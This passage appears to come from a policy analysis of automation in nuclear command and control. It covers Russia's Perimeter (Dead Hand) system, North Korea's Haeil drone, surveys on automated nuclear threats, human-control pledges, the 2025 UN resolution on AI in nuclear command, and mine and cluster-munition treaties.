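Existing promises of human control do not resolve the disagreement. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but note that states have not defined which actions this covers. A promise might therefore cover only the launch order.

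### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea claims to have a similar but smaller weapon. In March 2023, its state media announced the test of an underwater nuclear attack drone called Haeil, which means "tsunami". The drone had supposedly cruised for 59 hours and 12 minutes at depths of 80 to 150 metres, following an oval and figure-of-eight course, before its test warhead exploded. The next month, state media announced that a second version had covered a simulated 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours and 6 minutes. That is an average of about 14 kilometres an hour, or less than 8 knots.

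South Korea's military said North Korea's claims about its Haeil drone were probably exaggerated or fabricated. North Korea published photographs of the drone but nothing that would let outsiders check the claimed distance or endurance, and nobody has shown that North Korea has a nuclear warhead that works in the drone. Unlike Poseidon, Haeil apparently has no reactor. A slow drone with a range of 1,000 kilometres could threaten ports in South Korea and parts of Japan, but not the United States.

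If the claim is true, Haeil traveled for almost five times as long as Burevestnik did on its record flight, and it could have done so with batteries, a gyroscope and a timer.

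## Perimeter: automation in the launch decision

Machines control Poseidon and Burevestnik after people have launched them. Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in the mid-1980s, uses machines in giving the launch order itself. It is meant to let Russia retaliate with its missiles even if an American attack has killed everyone who would normally order a launch. Western writers usually call it Dead Hand.

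A Russian launch order normally starts with a briefcase called Cheget. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one, and the missile forces' command posts need a code from at least two of the three (Ryabikhin 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). Perimeter is the backup in case an attack destroys this network.

### From the preliminary command to the launch

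Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few people. Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces who had worked on it, later gave Wired an interview, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarizes. The journalist David Hoffman told its history in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Their accounts largely agree on the sequence of events.

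The leadership first has to activate the system by giving what Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, calls the preliminary command. This enables the command posts to transmit a launch order later but does not itself launch anything. The leadership would normally give the preliminary command only after early-warning satellites or radars had detected an attack.

Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Russian soil. They respond to explosions that have already happened, so a false radar warning cannot set them off. If they detect an explosion, the system checks its links to the General Staff. In Yarynich's account, if a link still works and there are no further signs of attack for 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, because somebody is presumably alive to give the order. If no link works, authority to launch passes to whoever is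 on duty in a deep bunker.

Hoffman describes three officers in a globe-shaped bunker. According to TWZ's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*, the crew would start the launch only if three indicators were all lit. These presumably stood for the preliminary command, the explosions and the loss of contact.

The crew would then fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. Podvig writes that any silo-based missiles that survived the attack would launch on receiving the order, without their crews doing anything. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

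*The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a blog post that shares its title with Hoffman's book, describes what was evidently a test. On 13 November 1984 a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an SS-18 left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites monitored the launch, which attracted little attention. Satellites could detect the missiles taking off but could not show that the first had transmitted the order to launch the second.

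Perimeter was also meant to calm leaders in a crisis. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed. Depp and Scharre accept that this reduces the pressure for a hasty decision, but point out that it also makes it easier for an accident to end in a nuclear launch.

### How automatic it was

In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials gave contradictory accounts of Perimeter. General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, said that once someone activated it in a crisis, it would launch all the missiles automatically. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said that the military had considered automatic launch and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a senior official at a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic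 version but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

The best evidence from the time is a 1985 document from the Communist Party's Central Committee, quoted on Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would hardly have written this if such a system had already been in service.

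The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) says that planners at the design stage considered a version in which the command rockets would launch unless someone sent an order to stop within a set time. They abandoned that version because they might have been unable to stop it.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "automatic", which can mean that a machine decides the conditions for retaliation exist, fires the command rockets, or launches a missile from its silo without its crew. Blair and Podvig agree that machines could launch missiles without their crews. Podvig objects that Blair treated this as evidence that the decision to retaliate was also automatic. By 2007 Blair was calling the system "semi-automatic".

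Podvig's statements are also hard to reconcile. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter had never had an automatic response, but in 2026 he wrote that the ability to work in automatic mode had existed in the 1980s. Both statements can be true if "Perimeter" means only the rockets and radio links, and the automatic mode belongs to the command posts that control them. Most likely, the Soviet equipment could have worked without a person at the last step, but the Soviets kept one there in practice.

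### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin repeats a claim that its central component uses artificial intelligence software, but says it is unconfirmed.

More evidence appeared in September 2026 in Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian group. The three organizations used procurement records, satellite images and soldiers' photographs to study Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. According to The Insider, the records mention at least 24 underground chambers and show particularly extensive work from 2018 onward, including about 20,000 metric tons of steel. A Russian colonel wrote in 2025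 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023.

Podvig rejects the headline because nobody had ever deactivated the system. He cites a chronology of the unit that runs the facility, which dates the start of construction to 1982. In his view, Russia has upgraded one of several reserve command posts, as any nuclear power might, without changing how the system works.

But the investigation also drew on the writings of Victor Khalin, a retired major-general who took part in the upgrade. He wrote that the system can now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In automated mode, a computer helps an operator who still takes the last step, while automatic mode has no such operator. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, takes this to mean that Russia can skip the final human decision once someone has activated the right mode. Khalin's words support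 the claim that Russia has this capability, but not that it keeps automatic mode switched on.

If the rule is to launch when a red light comes on, Podvig sees little difference between an officer who turns a key on seeing the light and a wire that connects the light to the lock. This is fair if the officer always follows the rule. The officer matters when a fault has turned on the light, because a person might notice that something is wrong and refuse. But an officer in a sealed bunker, cut off from headquarters, would have little information to justify refusing.

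### The same missiles under a different command

If an officer had switched Object 1335 from automated to automatic mode, Russia would have had nothing to report under New START, because no counted item would have changed. But the switch would have removed the last human decision between the preliminary command and the launch of perhaps hundreds of missiles.

A country can therefore automate its command system without automating its delivery vehicles, or the reverse. A person orders Poseidon's launch, and it then travels to its target autonomously. Perimeter would launch ordinary silo-based missiles, and the automation comes before they take off. A ban on nuclear drones would not affect Perimeter. A rule that a person must order every launch would not need to mention missiles, bombers or torpedoes, and it would still allow Poseidon. For this reason, Depp and Scharre want the United States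 to explicitly reject dead-hand systems as well as nuclear-armed drones.

The effect of an automated order still depends on the type of vehicle. The order could launch a surviving missile from its silo at once, but a bomber's crew could refuse it.

Counting the command rockets would not solve the problem either. The United States once had its own command rockets, Minuteman missiles fitted with transmitters. Command rockets show that a country has a backup way to send orders, but not whether a person or a machine would send them.

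### Threats that a machine would carry out

Perimeter is meant for retaliation, but a government could also automate a threat to use nuclear weapons first. Such threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation can make them more believable. They compare automating the threat to a move in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up control in the same way.

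*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This first version did not mention using nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Some read that a human would decide whether to launch. Others read that artificial intelligence would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

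The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and said whether Britain should defy it. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference |
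| Support for defying the threat | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Estimated risk of accidental use | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

The wording of the first survey favoured the theory because it included the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the other two surveys. They also showed each member of Parliament both nuclear threats, in random order, to get more information from a small sample.

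Making the nuclear threat explicit also had a large effect by itself. In the first survey, the share of participants who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat, whether automated or not. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent. But explicit threats had a drawback for Russia, because they increased support for higher British military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

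The members of Parliament were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, although their average estimate of the chance of a launch was hardly higher, at 39.1 percent compared with 38.5 percent for the non-automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. Either explanation is possible, but the effect may also be fragile. It was only 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04, and the tests appear to have looked for a difference in one direction only. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value and push it above the usual threshold of 0.05, though the nine-point result would probably remain significant.

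We can also learn little about Perimeter from the surveys. Their imaginary system would start a nuclear war over a conventional military operation, while Perimeter launches only after nuclear explosions. Most governments already expect a nuclear power to retaliate if someone destroys its capital, so automation adds much less credibility to that threat.

### Accidents and false alarms

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automating launch. They warn that the computers could malfunction, that an enemy could hack them, and that people tend to trust machines too much. They add that machine learning could make matters worse, because its decisions are harder to understand than those of a system with fixed rules, like Dead Hand.

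The best-known false alarm came in September 1983, when Soviet satellites signaled incoming missiles from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. Depp and Scharre explain that the satellites showed suspiciously few missiles and that ground radars had detected none. Podvig cautions that the episode is more complicated than most accounts suggest.

Podvig also cites a less familiar case from Yarynich's book, in which the Rocket Forces' command centre issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. Equipment that acted on any valid signal would not have recognized it.

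Perimeter has some protection against a false alarm like Petrov's, because it also requires explosions and a loss of contact. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring without an attack during a crisis, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence is weak, because an accidental nuclear explosion near a headquarters could set off the sensors and cut the links at the same time.

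Podvig worries more about the earlier steps, when people assess the warning and decide whether to give the preliminary command. In Ryabikhin's account of how far warning was automated, the designers of the Soviet early-warning satellites planned a visual channel that would let an operator judge the images, but it was later dropped. The designers argued that highly qualified experts had written the algorithm, while an operator had less training and was subject to emotion.

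Reducing the number of missiles would not necessarily lower the risk of an accidental launch. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that cutting the forces on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would leave that risk unchanged, because Russian forces would remain almost as vulnerable to a first strike.

### Who would accept a ban

An automatic threat can deter or coerce only if the adversary knows about it. Belyakov, who proposed such a system in 1985, wanted it to come "with a notification to the adversary". But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Russia did not openly confirm it until 2011. This suggests that it was meant mainly to ensure retaliation and reassure the country's own leaders, neither of which required the Americans to know about it. Russians have since invoked it publicly. In August 2025, after former Russian president Dmitry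 Medvedev alluded online to the Dead Hand, as Perimeter is also known, Donald Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement among nuclear powers against automated launch, which would go further than existing statements on human control. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible, because no government would share its launch software and risk revealing a weakness. The same secrecy makes it hard to prove that a threat of automated launch is real, so a government might bluff.

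Countries confident that their weapons could survive an attack would give up little by signing, but a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike would give up more. This is why Schwartz and Horowitz, like Depp and Scharre, want governments to protect their retaliatory forces instead of automating them. In 2019, two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued instead that shorter warning times meant the United States might need its own automated system.

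A ban would probably work better against automated systems meant for coercion than against those kept as secret backups. A government that wanted to frighten its rivals with such a system would have to announce it, and so would openly break the agreement or at least claim to. Russia could keep a system like Perimeter without saying anything. It might well accept a ban that let it keep Perimeter with a crew, but it might then be able to violate the ban just by changing the position of a switch inside a mountain.

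## Detargeting and human-control pledges: promises without verification

An agreement against automated launch would follow earlier agreements between nuclear powers about how they control their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1971, about eight months before SALT I, and several more have followed. These agreements have developed separately from the treaties that limit missiles and warheads, and the parties cannot check most of each other's promises.

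### The Accidents Agreement of 1971

The separation began in the SALT talks, when the two delegations gave the problem of accidental war to a special technical group while they kept arguing about launchers and missile defences. The group finished first, and on 30 September 1971 William Rogers, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in Washington. The agreement has no expiry date.

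In its first article, each government promises to guard against accidental or unauthorized use but decides for itself what that requires. If a computer launched missiles because of a faulty sensor, that would presumably count as an accident, but a government that trusted its computer could say in good faith that nothing needed improving. If a country's leaders had approved an automatic system and it launched exactly when they intended, the launch would be neither accidental nor unauthorized.

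The other main duties require each party to notify the other. Each must immediately report any incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. It must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. It must also announce planned missile launches in advance if the missiles will fly beyond its territory toward the other party. The parties were to send urgent messages over the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which they agreed on the same day to improve with satellite links.

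Only the duty to announce launches is easy to check, because satellites would detect an unannounced test. In 1988 the two governments extended the rule to every ICBM or SLBM launch and required at least 24 hours' notice.

A false alarm happens inside a warning centre, where the other side can't see it. The public learned only in the 1990s about the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled in September 1983. It is debatable whether the agreement required Moscow to report it, since Petrov dismissed it within minutes. If a report was required, Washington could not have detected the breach.

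France and Britain made similar agreements with the Soviet Union in 1976 and 1977, and India and Pakistan signed one on nuclear accidents in 2007. None of them gives inspectors access to launch controls.

### Clearing the targets

On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by 30 May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at targets day to day. The pledge is the closest precedent for a rule about a weapon's software, because it required changing only data in the guidance system. Neither side had to remove a warhead or close a silo, and every missile still counted as before under the arms treaties.

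The American Peacekeeper and Trident missiles could stay on alert with no target set. The Minuteman III's guidance computer needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Air Force aimed the missile at points in the open ocean. Russia reportedly gave its missiles an empty flight plan.

The real targets remained in storage, just as a car's navigation system keeps saved addresses after the driver clears the destination. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in 1997 that commanders could reload the coordinates within seconds. General Igor Sergeyev, then the head of Russia's missile forces, told American television that it would take minutes. Reloading would hardly delay a deliberate attack even if it took minutes.

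The declaration provided no way to verify detargeting, and START I, which took effect later that year, did not let inspectors read a guidance computer. Even if it had, they would have learned very little, because the crew could restore the targets soon after they left. Adding warheads to a missile, by contrast, takes people, vehicles and hours of work at an open silo, so a warhead count stays valid for a while after an inspection.

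The declaration made a political case for detargeting, saying that for the first time in nearly half a century, the two countries would not operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries. Clinton told Congress in January 1995 that no Russian missile was pointed at American children. This may well have been true at the time, but he could not have known it.

Defenders of detargeting could also point to a safety benefit. If a technical fault launched a Minuteman III, the missile would land in the sea instead of on a Russian city. Russian radar operators might even see during the flight that it was heading for open water, which could prevent retaliation. This benefit is worth having and doesn't depend on Russia's behaviour, but it applies only when a missile launches without a valid order. A president who believed a false warning would order an attack on real targets, and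 the crews would select them.

Detargeting may also have made Russia safer from an accidental American launch while giving the United States almost no protection from a Russian one. According to Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, a Russian missile launched by accident without a target would automatically revert to its main wartime target.

The United States had its own reason to keep the promise, since it did not want to hit a Russian city by mistake either. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the Obama administration said it would keep aiming its missiles at the open ocean and ask Russia to reconfirm its own commitment. Sixteen years after the declaration, the United States still could not verify that Russia was complying.

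Britain and Russia announced similar steps in February 1994, followed by China and Russia in September 1994 and China and the United States in 1998. According to News India Times (2026), India still calls for detargeting and for taking missiles off high alert, and since 1998 has sponsored a UN resolution on reducing nuclear danger.

### From targets to computers

In the 2020s, governments began making promises about artificial intelligence. In 2021, a commission set up by the U.S. Congress recommended that key states declare that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association has collected the statements that followed from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

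Britain promised in June 2022 that, whatever use it made of AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In a joint paper submitted that August to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated the promise in its nuclear policy review in October.

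"Informing" covers the people and machines that tell a president whether an attack is under way, and "executing" covers those that transmit and carry out the order. AI is already in use around these decisions. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing data. This use is consistent with the joint promise if a person takes part in every critical step, but the governments have not said which steps are critical.

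In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement, affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It does not mention what comes before or after that decision. This was the first time the United States and China had said this together, and they probably kept to what neither had reason to dispute.

The American policy continued after a change of president. Congress stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration told the NPT review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

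Kimball notes that the first draft of a wider, American-led political declaration on military AI, launched in 2023, included the same promise in the language of the joint paper, but the current version does not.

Russia's wording is looser. In its report to the 2026 conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top leaders. That could describe Perimeter even in automatic mode, since the leadership has to activate it first. In December 2024, Russia had also objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. This is true, though the objection also suits a country with Perimeter.

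China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. On its face, this is unusually broad because it covers weapons as well as decisions. But the sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, and China can decide which systems are "relevant".

India has worded its position three ways within a year. In November 2025, its delegate told a UN committee that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans", according to a machine transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). In February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri referred more broadly to "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could include decisions to move or arm them. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, returned to the narrower version,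 telling the committee that humans should decide whether to use the weapons.

These may just be different speakers' word choices. News India Times reports that India also said in the October statement that it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. India presented human control only as a principle it supports.

### What the words cover

The table compares the pledges by the stages they name. "Unclear" means that the wording could include a stage but does not say so.

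| Pledge | Informing the decision | Decision to use | Carrying out the order | Delivery vehicle after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | unclear | yes | unclear | unclear |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | yes | yes | yes | not named |
| United States and China, November 2024 | no | yes | no | no |
| China, November 2025 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
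| United States, May 2026 | yes | yes | yes | not named |
| Russia, 2026 | unclear | unclear | unclear | not named |
| Pakistan, statement to the UN | no | yes | no | no |
| India, October 2026 | no | yes | no | no |

None of the pledges names a missile, bomber or torpedo. Britain's comes closest to covering a weapon in flight, because it says "our nuclear weapons" and "at all times". If the pledge is taken literally, Britain would break it every time it fired a Trident missile, since nobody can recall the missile after launch. The government must have meant that politicians would keep the power to decide, as the word "political" suggests.

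The word "executing" in the joint paper raises the same difficulty, because a missile's flight is critical to executing a launch order. The United States, Britain and France all have ballistic missiles, so they can't have meant to promise human control during the flight. The sensible reading is that the promise ends when the weapon leaves its launcher. On that reading, Russia could sign the Western text without changing anything about Poseidon, however long the torpedo travels after launch.

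The American wording goes a little further by mentioning decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. A president can order crews to stop firing and can recall bombers, but not missiles already in flight, so the pledge covers ending a campaign of strikes, not stopping each weapon.

### The UN resolution of 2025

In 2025, Mexico proposed a resolution to turn these national statements into a common rule on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack, help them decide and carry their orders. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using the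 weapons.

The two paragraphs differ slightly in scope. The demand covers command systems "including those that integrate" AI, so it also applies to older automation with fixed rules, which would include Perimeter's sensors and command rockets. The call for published policies applies only to systems that integrate AI. A commentary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses AI in this context to mean systems trained on large amounts of data, as opposed to systems that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, a government could publish the policy, follow it exactly and still keep a fixed-rule system that can launch without a person.

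Neither paragraph covers delivery vehicles. A torpedo's navigation computer is part of the weapon, not of the system that orders its release. Some governments wanted a wider scope. Pakistan argued, according to RSIS, that the text left out risks outside command and control. Egypt told the committee that it was concerned about AI throughout a nuclear weapon's life, and regretted that the negotiators had given up much of the original ambition.

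The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

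The American, British and French votes against the resolution look odd, since the three governments had been promising much the same thing since 2022. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, says that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and restates their promise of human control in the next sentence. The resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but none for command systems. The complaint is accurate, but it seems a weak reason to vote no. Japan had a similar concern about the balance between risks and opportunities, but abstained.

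RSIS suggests, more plausibly, that nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding resolution. American behaviour in the same session supports this. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

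According to RSIS, Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. India said that governments did not yet share an understanding of the concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command systems, and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers.

Switzerland voted for the resolution but said that it did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons or explain concretely how the follow-up work should proceed. Governments that publish a policy may inform other countries about it voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", but the resolution does not provide for anyone to check what they say.

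Delivery vehicles also came up in the same debate. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) calls Russia's new nuclear systems "novel and destabilizing" and objects that Russia tested Poseidon and its nuclear-powered cruise missile while the committee was meeting. The statement does not connect either weapon to the promise of human control.

### After the resolution

The resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's 2026 agenda, and India made its October statement during that session's disarmament debate. The full Assembly normally votes on the First Committee's proposals in December, so it could not adopt a successor resolution before then.

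Outside the UN, governments have made little progress in deciding what the pledges require. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on how each would put the "human in the loop" principle into practice. He wants no physical connection between AI early-warning software and launch systems, and a ban on AI software that selects nuclear targets. He also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in command systems. The reports would give the experts something to question, but each government would choose what to include.

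In the same speech, Kimball proposed that the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. He put the United States and Russia at fewer than 800 launchers each, China at about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France at about 96 together. Other countries could monitor the freeze remotely using their own intelligence, much as Washington and Moscow did under SALT I. He offered no comparable way to check whether software is choosing targets.

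### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, nine months after New START expired, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. It was the first three-way meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four numbered points. The first three deal with UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

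The fourth point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. It adds that the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no limits on weapons and gives no start date for the dialogue.

The declaration does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons, although Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, writes that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Trump told NBC he had discussed AI with Xi and that they agreed guardrails were good, but Trump's account does not mention nuclear weapons.

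The planned dialogue could take up human control, since "reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to include it. China's usual objection to three-way arms talks, the small size of its arsenal, would not apply to a promise about who makes the launch decision. China and the United States had already made that promise together in 2024, and Russia had told the NPT conference in 2026 that human judgement was decisive. The three leaders could have repeated the Biden-Xi sentence without changing any weapons or accepting inspections, but they left it out of their declaration. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

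## Mines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons: treaties that define a weapon by what it does on its own

Treaties on mines and cluster munitions define a weapon by what it does on its own, whereas the pledges on nuclear launch describe only what people will do. Since 1907, governments have agreed on definitions based on what sets a weapon off, how long it stays dangerous after people leave it, or whether it finds its own target.

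### Mines and torpedoes at sea

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. Both navies laid them in large numbers during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Some broke loose, drifted for months and sank fishing boats and merchant ships after the fighting had ended.

Governments adopted Convention VIII, on automatic submarine contact mines, at The Hague in 1907. Article 1 forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss their target.

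The one-hour rule limits how long a drifting mine can remain dangerous without human control. An hour is long enough for mines dropped by a fleeing warship to threaten its pursuer, but after that a mechanism must make them harmless. A plug that dissolved in seawater and let the mine flood could do this.

"Control" is the weak word in the rule. A drifting mine receives no orders, so in a strict sense nobody controls it once it enters the water. The drafters presumably meant that the crew were still close enough to watch it or warn other ships. Article 3 similarly requires a government that stops watching its anchored mines to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

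The convention provided for no inspections. It applied only if every country in the war had joined it, and Russia had not, so it did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. But naval lawyers still treat its main rules as customary law. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an influential restatement of the law of naval warfare, repeats the convention's rule on torpedoes.

### Mines on land

The most exact rules for land mines are in Amended Protocol II, which governments adopted in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocol is strictest about anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, since nobody can record exactly where each one lands. At least 90 percent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

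If an aircraft scatters 10,000 of these mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain intact after a month, but no more than ten to still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism fails as often as the protocol allows, the backup, self-deactivation, has to disable at least 99% of the remaining mines. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part that the mine needs, such as a battery, which will go flat even if the rest of the electronics has failed.

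Under the protocol, anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must either meet the same technical standards or be in a minefield that soldiers fence, mark and watch. A government can therefore use human supervision instead of an automatic time limit.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines altogether. It defines one as a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill. The definition in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons uses the words "primarily designed", which left room to argue that a mine with a second purpose was exempt. Mines designed to explode under vehicles fall outside the treaty's ban.

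Under this definition, the Claymore, an American mine that fires steel balls in one direction, is lawful when a soldier watching the ground fires it with a switch, but banned when it has a tripwire, because the victim sets it off. New START did not distinguish between missiles by what triggered them.

### A submunition that finds its own target

A cluster munition scatters small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area, and many do not explode until somebody disturbs them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons, but Article 2 exempts a munition that meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each of these must weigh more than four kilograms, be "designed to detect and engage a single target object", and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

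The German SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies. It releases two submunitions that descend slowly, scan the ground with heat and radar sensors, and fire if they detect an armoured vehicle. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon works similarly, but one bomb carries 40 submunitions, too many to qualify.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions treats a weapon's ability to pick a target by itself as a point in its favour. The drafters wanted to prevent indiscriminate effects and unexploded bombs, and a submunition that attacks only a target it detects, such as a tank, should cause less of both than one that explodes wherever it falls. Neither this convention nor the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans mines that react to a person, treats the absence of a human decision as a harm in itself.

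### Why a fuse is easy to regulate

A mine's behaviour is fixed by its fuse, so an engineer can take one apart and see whether it responds to pressure, a tripwire or a magnetic field. An army can check mines against the protocol's failure rates without opening them, by laying a few thousand inert ones with working electronics and counting how many are still active after 120 days.

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty must publish annual reports on the types and numbers of mines they hold. The reports must also include the mines' dimensions, photographs and a description of the fusing, to help the people who clear minefields. Nuclear powers have never exchanged comparable information about how their weapons are triggered.

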